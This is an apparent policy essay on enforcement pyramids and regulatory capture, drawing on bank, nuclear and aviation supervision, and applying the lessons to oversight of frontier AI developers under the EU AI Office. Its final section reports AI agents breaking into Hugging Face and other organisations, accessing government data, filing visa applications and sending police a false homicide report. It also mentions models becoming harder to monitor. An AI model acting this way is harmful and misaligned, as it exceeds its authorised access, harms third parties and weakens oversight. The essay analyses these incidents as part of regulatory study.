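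Prosecutors treated KPMG, one of the four surviving firms, differently in August 2005. KPMG admitted selling wealthy clients tax shelters that generated at least $11 billion in false losses, and prosecutors deferred the charge. The firm paid $456 million, closed two parts of its tax practice and accepted permanent limits on the rest. A former SEC chairman monitored it for three years. Prosecutors also charged former partners, but a judge later dismissed most of those cases because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying the defendants' legal fees.

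KPMG may have accepted the settlement's hard terms because it had just seen Andersen collapse, in which case the top sanction had made the sanctions below it more effective. Prosecutors may also have offered the settlement because they could not risk losing another firm. If KPMG had failed, only three large audit firms would have remained, and because a large company often can't hire its own consultants as auditors, it might have had only one to choose from. Both explanations could be true, in which case using the top sanction once made KPMG more willing to settle and the authorities less able to use that sanction again.

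The settlement ended KPMG's sale of the tax shelters but did not prevent other misconduct. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million, partly because senior auditors had used leaked lists of the audits that their regulator planned to inspect.

### What the middle sanctions can do

The cost of a middle sanction can depend on how quickly a company fixes the problem, whereas a fine costs the same whether the fix takes a week or a year. If a ban on new releases costs a developer $20 million a day until it can show that it reports incidents properly, fixing the problem in ten days costs $200 million in lost business, and taking 60 days costs $1.2 billion. The agency doesn't need to guess the right size for a penalty, and the developer's engineers have a reason to want the work done.

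An agency can also learn more about a company from some middle sanctions. The NRC's extra inspections and KPMG's monitor looked for unreported faults, whereas the investigation ends when an agency fines a company or closes it. An agency can also lift a cap or dismiss a monitor if it has made a mistake, but it could not have revived Andersen.

An agency might withhold approval for a frontier developer's next model, limit how many customers can use it, or assign an outside team to run the developer's tests. Existing customers could keep using the current model while the developer fixed the problem. This approach would not help if the current model were dangerous, and a ban on release would not stop the developer from using the new model internally. The agency would need people inside the company to check for internal use.

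A race between developers also makes middle sanctions harsher than they look. A company that expects its next model to decide its future may see a three-month delay as almost as bad as closure. It would then lobby as hard against the delay as against closure, and the agency would need about as much political support to impose either.

### When the top sanction is force

In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) limits his earlier claim that a harsher top sanction makes persuasion work better. The paper considers pyramids that end in violence and cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, which found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. A nonviolent movement did worse when a violent wing fought alongside it, although the wing should have made the movement's threats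 more credible. Braithwaite concludes that this refutes the benign big gun as a general theory, though he does not rule out violence altogether.

Braithwaite's argument concerns armed force, not the loss of a licence, so it does not apply to the NRC's shutdown order. It would be relevant to an international AI agreement that states enforced by military means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. By Braithwaite's reasoning, such a threat might drive developers and their governments to hide their work instead of reporting it.

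### An agency that must borrow its sanctions

An international agency for AI would probably have no power to fine or close a developer. Braithwaite considered a similar problem in developing economies, where regulators often cannot afford a tall enforcement pyramid. He proposed that a weak regulator escalate by bringing in more partners at each step, which increases the pressure on a company without adding to the regulator's own powers. A poor country's forestry agency, for example, might begin by talking to a foreign logging company, then involve a campaign group, then the company's customers abroad, and finally the authorities in the company's home country.

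The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked in roughly this way for decades. Its inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 member states. The board can call on the country to remedy the breach and refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw its assistance and suspend a country's membership rights.

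The results of IAEA referrals have depended on the Security Council. The IAEA's board referred North Korea in 1993 and again in 2003, after the country announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. The board referred Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December. The board referred Syria in 2011, but Russia protected it and the council took no action. The board treated Libya more leniently because it had disclosed its own weapons programme. In 2004 it reported Libya to the council for information only and praised its cooperation.

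Iran's case also fits Braithwaite's warning about force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and some Iranian officials accused it of preparing the way for the attack. The inspectors lost access to the sites they most needed to see. Israel had its own reasons for attacking, but an agency cannot expect candid reports if its findings may lead to an attack.

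In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an international technology stability board for AI "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release.

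Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. The board is not based on a treaty and cannot fine a bank, but each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital. The banks comply because their home regulators enforce the standard, so the board needs no sanctions of its own. A technology stability board might likewise name the models that had crossed a dangerous threshold and let each country decide what the developers of those models had to do.

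On 22 September Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, signed a statement backing the idea of an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Several leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, so such an institution would lack what makes the Financial Stability Board effective, a willing regulator in the firms' home country.

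Other countries could still act together by barring a developer's models from their markets. Suppose that a developer earns $50 billion a year and that full reporting would cost it $3 billion in delays. If Canada accounts for 3 percent of the developer's revenue and bars its models, the developer loses $1.5 billion and would rather leave Canada than comply. If countries with another 12 percent join in, the developer would lose $7.5 billion and would probably comply. But each country would lose the use of the models and might hope that the others would act without it. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs.

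Such a group would need a member with the legal power to remove models, which the European Union has. In November an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to back Canada's board and make full use of the EU's own sanctions. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Solomon told reporters on 3 December that the board had become more urgent, but he would not confirm that it would be set up (Global News, 2026, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*).

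## Whether long contact makes supervisors lenient

The US Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks it supervises. These examiners deal with the same managers for years, sometimes working inside the bank. An agency with staff inside seven AI developers would be in a similar position, so bank supervision is the closest available test of the claim that familiarity makes officials lenient.

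In 2009, after the banking crisis, the New York Fed, which supervises much of Wall Street, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its conduct, according to his Senate testimony (Beim, 2014). His 27-page report described managers who used consensus and layers of vetting to water down findings, and examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors, according to Common Dreams (2014). Some of the staff he interviewed thought that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and had therefore been slower to find problems and to press banks to fix them.

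One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reports that senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark and he refused. Three weeks is too short for friendships with bankers to explain much, so the remark suggests that new staff learned deference from their colleagues. If so, replacing individual examiners would not have helped. But Beim relied on interviews and had no second agency for comparison, so his report cannot show how often deference changed a decision.

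### A dismissal at the New York Fed

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra sued, claiming that she had been fired for doing what Beim had recommended, according to CU Times (2014). The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed her for poor performance.

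A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2014 because the whistleblower law Segarra relied on did not cover the supervisory guidance at issue, so the court never decided why she lost her job. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published parts of the recordings that September.

In one recording, Carmen Segarra's colleagues at the New York Fed discuss a meeting with Goldman about a transaction that their team leader considered legal but shady. One of them worries that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that companies tell inspectors more when the relationship is friendly. But the information is useful only if the agency sometimes acts on it, and the recordings give little sign that the team meant to.

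A Senate subcommittee discussed the recordings in a November 2014 hearing on regulatory capture. Its chairman said that former employees' reports, including some about the examiners at JPMorgan Chase, suggested a return to business as usual (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*). Dudley disagreed that a bank supervisor is like a policeman on the beat and said the job was more like a fire warden's, making sure the building will not burn down. Even in that role, a supervisor has to be able to take drastic action in an emergency.

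### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had once held over $200 billion in assets, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific, a legal research blog. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, the Fed official in charge of bank supervision, blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also wrote that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

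When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices to fix a weakness), about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners saw problems in 2020, 2021 and 2022 with the bank's handling of interest rates, which later contributed to its failure, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They downgraded the bank's management rating in August 2022 and began to draft an enforcement agreement, which they had not finished when depositors ran seven months later.

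Familiarity does not explain this delay well. The bank had grown so fast that in 2021 it moved into a stricter category of supervision, and a largely new team took over. The team needed time to learn about the bank and was slow to change its ratings. Staff also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr attributed this partly to a policy shift that promoted "a less assertive supervisory approach", as Finadium, a financial research firm, quotes the review.

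bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the conclusions about this shift the review's most interesting and also its most nebulous. The Fed was judging itself, and examiners whom everyone was criticising had reason to say that their superiors had held them back. Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, under whom the shift supposedly took place, disputed the account. The Fed's inspector general later made a separate review, which a senior Fed official said reinforced Barr's results. Among its recommendations, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) called for guidance that would make supervisors of large banks look at future risks as well as current financial figures.

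An AI agency could repeat this failure even with staff who had never met the developer. All 31 findings were at the base of the enforcement pyramid, and the Fed had no rule for moving to the next step once findings reached a certain number or age. The NRC's action matrix has such a rule for nuclear plants.

### Two examiners at the same bank

The strongest statistical evidence comes from American banks with state charters, which are supervised by both their state's regulator and a federal one, either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law let the two regulators alternate examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. Comparisons between regulators are unreliable when banks choose their regulator by choosing their charter, as they normally do, but here the schedule determined which regulator examined a bank.

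*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how state and federal examiners rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010 as they took turns examining them. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). If the two groups were equally strict, each would make about half of the downgrades and half of the upgrades.

| Type of state-chartered bank | Downgrades made by federal examiners | Upgrades made by federal examiners |
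|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other banks, which the FDIC examines | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

The gap between the two groups was widest on the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal visits, banks held slightly more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, while their lending grew as fast as before. Some banks began adjusting their figures about six months before a federal visit.

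Leniency was also associated with later distress. A bank was 40 percent more likely to later become severely distressed if the gap between its harsher federal grade and its state grade was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they cannot prove leniency caused the distress. They also accept that an economy may need some risky banks.

State and federal examiners both returned repeatedly to the same banks. State examiners were no more familiar with those banks, at least by the calendar, so repeated contact alone cannot explain the gap. The largest influence Agarwal and colleagues found was the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by about half, presumably because state officials feared for local jobs and credit. This suggests that a California agency whose budget depends on taxes from AI companies would be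 under more pressure than a body that answers to the whole country.

State examiners also behaved more like federal ones where the state spent more of its budget on training and where more of its examiners had over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank made no consistent difference. If long service softened officials, the most experienced teams would have been the most lenient, but they were not. However, the figures measure years in the profession, which an examiner may have spent at many different banks.

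These banks were also small, with average assets in 1996 of $95 million in one group and $160 million in the other, and their examiners visited and left. So the study does not test what happens to an official who spends years inside a giant bank.

### The prospect of a job in industry

Officials may be lenient because they hope for a job with the firm, like the official in the earlier example who overlooks a false report. Economists call this a quid pro quo. A rival theory, regulatory schooling, holds that firms hire officials for what they know. Officials who want to be hired then have reason to enforce the rules strictly, which shows their skill, or to favour complicated rules, which makes that skill scarcer.

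Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the two theories using career data from a professional networking site on 34,064 people who had worked for an American bank regulator. If officials went easy on banks in exchange for jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector when and where enforcement was harsh, but slightly more did. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times, which fits the idea that they came to learn the new rules.

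Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "naïve" and say it does not settle the matter. Their sample includes anyone who listed a job at the Fed, so many of the people in it never examined a bank. Banks also need staff who understand regulators when enforcement is harsh, so they would hire more former officials then whether or not those officials had done them favours.

Studies of firms that hire former regulators are similarly ambiguous. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, which covers American financial firms between 2001 and 2015, found that when a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose on average by 0.6 percent more than its industry's. Investors might have been expecting favours from the agency or better risk management.

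Whether ambition makes an official strict or lenient may depend on how many employers there are. Suppose a job at an AI developer is worth 10 to an official. Overlooking a developer's false report raises the official's chance of a job there by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. Exposing the report raises the chance of a job at each of the other six developers by 1 point, which is worth about 0.6 in total, slightly more than overlooking it. With only three other developers, exposing it would be worth 0.3, less than overlooking it. And if the other developers see the exposure as a warning about the official, the official gains nothing from it. A bank examiner can choose among thousands of employers, so the reassuring results from banking probably overstate how strict ambition would make officials in frontier AI.

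Evidence from Australian nursing homes, a setting closer to Braithwaite's own work, is less reassuring. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, surveyed inspectors and found three separate forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes faced in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two forms were associated with hoping for a future job in the industry, but not with having worked in it before.

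Because the three forms of capture were distinct, an inspector who sympathised with a nursing home's difficulties might still punish it, and one who disliked the industry might avoid confrontation. This undermines the idea that some people are prone to capture and that an agency could identify them at a job interview. Makkai and Braithwaite see capture as a product of situations, so it is more useful to ask which decisions put an official under pressure. However, their survey measured attitudes, and a sympathetic inspector may still write an accurate report.

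### Southwest Airlines

Southwest's voluntary disclosure in 2007 combined all of these pressures in one FAA office. That March, the airline reported that dozens of its Boeing 737s had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. The disclosure programme spares an airline a fine only if it stops the violation at once, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft for more than a week, on about 1,450 flights. When it inspected them, it found cracks in several.

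The FAA supervisor in charge of Southwest's maintenance knew that the aircraft were still flying and accepted the disclosure anyway. The Southwest manager who dealt with him on compliance had been an inspector in the same FAA office. Two of the supervisor's inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. When complaints inside the FAA achieved little, they went to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, which Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

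This case is the clearest evidence for critics of long contact, because a friendly official used a leniency scheme to protect an airline from the consequences of a continuing breach. Yet Boutris and Peters had also dealt with Southwest for years, and they wanted to ground the aircraft. The main difference was that their supervisor could accept a disclosure on his own authority. An AI agency would run the same risk if it let one official decide whether a developer's self-report earned a reduced penalty, even if the rest of its staff were honest.

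### Rotation

After the Southwest case, the transport department's inspector general recommended that the FAA rotate its supervisors periodically. The NRC already limits how long its resident inspectors may spend at one nuclear plant, normally to seven years. Rotation should help if leniency comes from personal ties, but it does little if the leniency comes from the habits of the whole office, as Beim's interviews suggested, or from instructions from the top, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

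There is little evidence that rotation works on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not make their reports honest, and a change of staff at the New York Fed did harm. In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades. The Fed's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed's examiners had spotted risks in the unit and planned to examine it but never did, and that the team had lost much of its knowledge of the unit in a 2011 reorganisation.

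The drawback of rotation for an agency short of experts is the time each newcomer spends learning. Suppose the agency has 35 technical staff, five for each developer, and an official needs six months to understand a developer's systems well enough to question its engineers. If everyone moves every three years, learning takes up a sixth of all staff time, the equivalent of nearly six of the 35 people. If everyone moves every year, it takes up half. Staggering the moves so that no more than two of the five change in any year keeps some experienced staff on each team but does not reduce the total time spent learning.

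### Colleagues from elsewhere

Another remedy leaves officials in place and adds someone with no ties to the firm. Bank supervision provides a rough test of this remedy. State and federal examiners both oversaw each bank every year until they began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks before and after the change with similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. After the change, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. They also spent less on dealing with examiners, which was the purpose of the law.

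The stricter outsider had more effect when present every year than when visiting every other time. This may be because the two examiners worked side by side or because the stricter one was there more often. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either one is a reason to bring the outsider in frequently.

This remedy seems to require little staff time from an AI agency. If an official from another developer's supervisory team joined each team for two weeks every quarter, the visits would take 56 weeks a year across the seven developers, a little more than one full-time post. The visitor could also compare how two developers had handled the same kind of incident, which an official who knows only one of them cannot do.

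The visitor needs some power, however. According to the inspector general, a Fed team separate from the regular supervisors recommended a full examination of the JPMorgan unit in 2009, but the New York Fed did not carry it out. An agency could require the visitor's signature before it closes a case or reduces a penalty, which would have stopped the Southwest supervisor from accepting the disclosure alone. In a field as small as frontier AI, some visitors will also have friends at the developer, so the agency would have to ask about those friendships before the visit.

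### Cooling-off periods

American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Congress adopted the rule in 2004 after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which had hidden money for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The federal examiner in charge of Riggs had advised against formal action in 2001 and joined the bank the following year. After the Southwest case, the FAA adopted a two-year rule that stops airlines from using a former inspector who recently oversaw them as their representative before the agency.

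Few studies measure whether such rules make officials stricter. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for them. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can report, but an official who has watched lenient colleagues get good jobs can expect the same reward without any agreement. Protecting whistleblowers or monitoring meetings therefore does little about this form of collusion, while closing the revolving door between regulator and industry can prevent it. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that closing it also has drawbacks.

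The harm to agencies is mostly the loss of skilled staff. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators' staff with postgraduate degrees left about two years sooner than others, and that the median stay was six years. Of the people who joined in 1988, 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with about 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. Amit Seru, one of the three researchers, thinks that barring moves between agencies and industry would be devastating for agencies that depend on a steady supply of skilled people, PBS reports.

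In AI, the effect of a post-employment ban depends on how many companies it covers. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year at any developer and $300,000 elsewhere, a one-year ban from all seven developers would cost her $700,000 when she left the agency, and she would know this before she joined. A ban covering only the developer she had supervised would cost her almost nothing, because six others could hire her. The narrow ban removes her main reason to please that developer, but she still has a reason to impress its rivals. It gives no protection against an official who wants a reputation for leniency throughout the industry.

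Makkai and Braithwaite's results support this kind of rule more than a ban on recruiting from developers, because hopes of leaving for industry were linked to two forms of capture, and past work in industry only to the third. An agency could also employ developers' former staff to interpret logs and test results and let other officials decide on sanctions, because the inspectors who lacked toughness tended to be former senior managers.

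### Published reasons

Beim found that secrecy at the New York Fed obstructed action and gave gatekeepers power that they used to protect the banks. Bank ratings and most mild enforcement measures in the United States are confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its depositors did not know about the 31 findings. Agarwal and colleagues also found that state and federal examiners disagreed less about publicly traded banks. This may be because market prices and bond ratings helped the weaker examiners see problems, or because state officials wanted to please the local owners of privately held banks.

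If the agency published its reasons only when it punished someone, its officials could become more reluctant to punish. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already thought they needed too much evidence before they could act, and an official who must defend every warning letter in public will send fewer. The agency could avoid this by also publishing its reasons for not acting, which it would keep on file as suggested earlier. It might publish them, without technical secrets, whenever a finding stayed open for more than, say, 90 days.

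If each of seven developers had 20 such findings a year and each explanation took half a day, the agency would spend only 70 working days a year on them, about a third of one person's time. Bank supervisors keep their findings secret partly because depositors might panic, and publication could likewise lead an AI developer's customers to leave over a finding that later proved minor. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce that risk, but outsiders would then learn of an official's leniency only after the fact.

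## How regulators have dealt with AI developers in 2025 and 2026

No agency has supervised frontier developers for as long as the New York Fed has supervised Wall Street, but the European Union's AI Office comes closest. Its officials have held regular talks with developers since 2025. The office is part of the European Commission, which has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. American and Australian authorities have dealt with some of the same companies in very different ways.

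### A year of talks without penalties

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The European Commission said in its published answers that companies that signed the code could rely on it to demonstrate compliance and would enjoy "increased trust" because they were open about their methods. The AI Office would mainly check whether they kept to the code. If a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, the office would assume good faith and offer help. A company that did not sign had to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It could also expect more requests for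 information and for access to its models, since the office would know less about it.

This resembles Harrington's watch list, except that his firms earn the agency's trust by passing an inspection. A developer joined the EU's trusted group by sending in a signed form, and it could withdraw its signature at any time. The signature still gave the office specific commitments to check. It could also lower a later fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

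Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and that Meta refused to sign. Signing was a poor predictor of which developers could contain their models. By late August 2026, there had been high-profile hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed, and from Meta, which had not. Signing may have better predicted which companies would be open with the office, but only the office has seen enough to judge that.

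In that first year, the office mainly held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and adds that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. This matches Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate if it fails. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, calls the approach in this period "very cooperative".

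During that year the office could not back its persuasion with sanctions, but every developer knew the date from which it could. Scholz's warning about firms that foresee an end to cooperation did not apply, because a developer that misled the office in the spring would face the same officials in August, when they could recommend a fine.

### How the incidents came to light

The first serious test came in July 2026, just before the fining powers began. The table lists five incidents. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it. The dates for Anthropic's three break-ins come from Anadolu Agency's report of July 2026, and the Philadelphia case comes from Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

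| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia | June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in mid-September. |
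| An Anthropic model filed visa applications with the State Department | May to August | Anthropic told the government and published an account in October. |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide | July | Anthropic disclosed it in the autumn. |

In the Hugging Face case the victim went public first, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own role in the attack. Anthropic's disclosure is somewhat better evidence of candour, since press reports mention no victim that had already come forward. But it came three days before the Commission could start fining developers and about ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and either event could have prompted it.

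Both companies briefed the Commission on their break-ins before they published their accounts. Developers already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. The briefings therefore suggest that a year of talks had some effect, at least for incidents that were likely to become public anyway.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence and said the regime's credibility depended on penalties. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the French nonprofit SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years and the Commission should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Her reasoning matches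 the earlier arithmetic about reputation, in which an agency's first serious case changes what every developer expects.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information soon after its powers began, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, gives 29 August, which is too late for the first letters because on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had already been contacted.

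The letters' title, "Simple request for information", also caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. For AI products the office supervises, the Act distinguishes a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a request by formal decision. General-purpose models fall under Article 91, which makes no such distinction. The developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply. The requests to model developers were therefore binding despite their title. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe.

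According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets of letters. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they respected copyright. This was close to a textbook escalation from an informal approach to a formal demand.

The other set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Many of these companies had signed the code and had been talking to the office for a year. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew attention to the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) relays Euronews' report that both had already provided documents voluntarily, which the office judged insufficient.

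The office thus escalated against companies that had cooperated as well as those that had not. That partly answers Yeung's complaint that the pyramid does not account for the seriousness of a breach, because the office did not let good relations excuse a break-in. But if a candid developer receives the same letter as a silent one, it has less reason to cooperate unless its candour is rewarded later, such as when the Commission decides on a fine.

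The Commission's tone hardened during the autumn. In September a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself. On 9 October dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had said OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. The same day, the EU's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

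On Friday 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon. The companies had been filing incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and which models were responsible. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

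By Virkkunen's account, the first round of requests asked about safeguards in general, and detailed questions about incidents came only in November. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which also relays Euronews, confuses the order when it describes the first requests as concerning the two summer break-ins. The Commission formally requested a full count more than three months after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

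### The rest of the EU's pyramid

The Act gives the Commission several further options, which the table lists roughly from mild to severe. The Act does not require the Commission to use them in that order.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss the problem with the developer before a formal request | Optional |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Must state its purpose and legal basis |
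| Evaluation (Article 92) | Obtain access to the model and test it | Mainly for when the developer's information is insufficient |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Accept the developer's own offer to reduce a risk, and make it binding | The developer has to make the offer |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | Reducing a risk requires serious concern arising from an evaluation |
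| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requires intent or negligence, and a hearing first |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Tell the developer to limit the model's sale or take it off the EU market | Must be "necessary and appropriate" |

On paper, this is the fullest pyramid any frontier developer faces. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a $600 million fine, 200 times New York's maximum. The binding commitments resemble the KPMG settlement, since the company proposes a remedy and the authority closes the case in return for an enforceable promise. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order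 to stop using a system would hurt more than a fine.

The top step is weaker than it looks. Under Article 93 the Commission "may request" that a developer withdraw a model, and the sanction for refusing is the fine in Article 101. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU. Withdrawing its models for a year would cost it $5 billion, more than eight times the largest single fine, so a developer that compared only those two numbers would refuse. But a developer that refused would also risk further fines, lose European customers and endanger its products, because the AI Office supervises the chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own models. The Commission might then have to act against those products to make the withdrawal effective.

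The Act also does not require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model, although they must notify the Commission if they are building one of the most advanced models. The Commission can therefore at best react quickly, a weakness that worries advocates of licensing.

Draft EU procedural rules would give the Commission more time to fine AI developers. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer that hid an incident in 2026 could then be fined for it well into the 2030s, which raises the chance that the incident comes to light while a fine is still possible. Companies would see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers.

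No step above a request for information had become public by late November. On 24 November, Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information. The open letter supporting Canada's proposal calls for the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### The dispute over testing

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations happened while developers were testing their models, and some lawyers think the Act does not apply to them because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

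The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it can enforce the law against any developer "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The text gives the Commission some support, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But a developer can reply that it meant to test its model in isolation, and that an accidental escape is different from choosing to test in the real world. No court has decided the question.

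If the developers are right, the AI Office would have no enforcement pyramid for the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm. It could still ask what happened, but a developer would have a legal argument for refusing to answer. The Commission's own reading also leaves gaps, because Regnier tied its powers to effects on the EU's market. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in California and reached only Australian or American systems might fall outside those powers. That may be why the Commission asked in November which incidents had affected Europe.

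Neither the Commission nor a developer has much reason to force a decision yet. The developer can answer the Commission's questions while reserving its legal position, and the Commission can collect the answers without testing its case in court. This suits regulation by persuasion, but each side knows that the other may be bluffing. Fining a developer for an incident during testing would end the uncertainty, but the Commission might lose in court.

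### Staff, models and Washington

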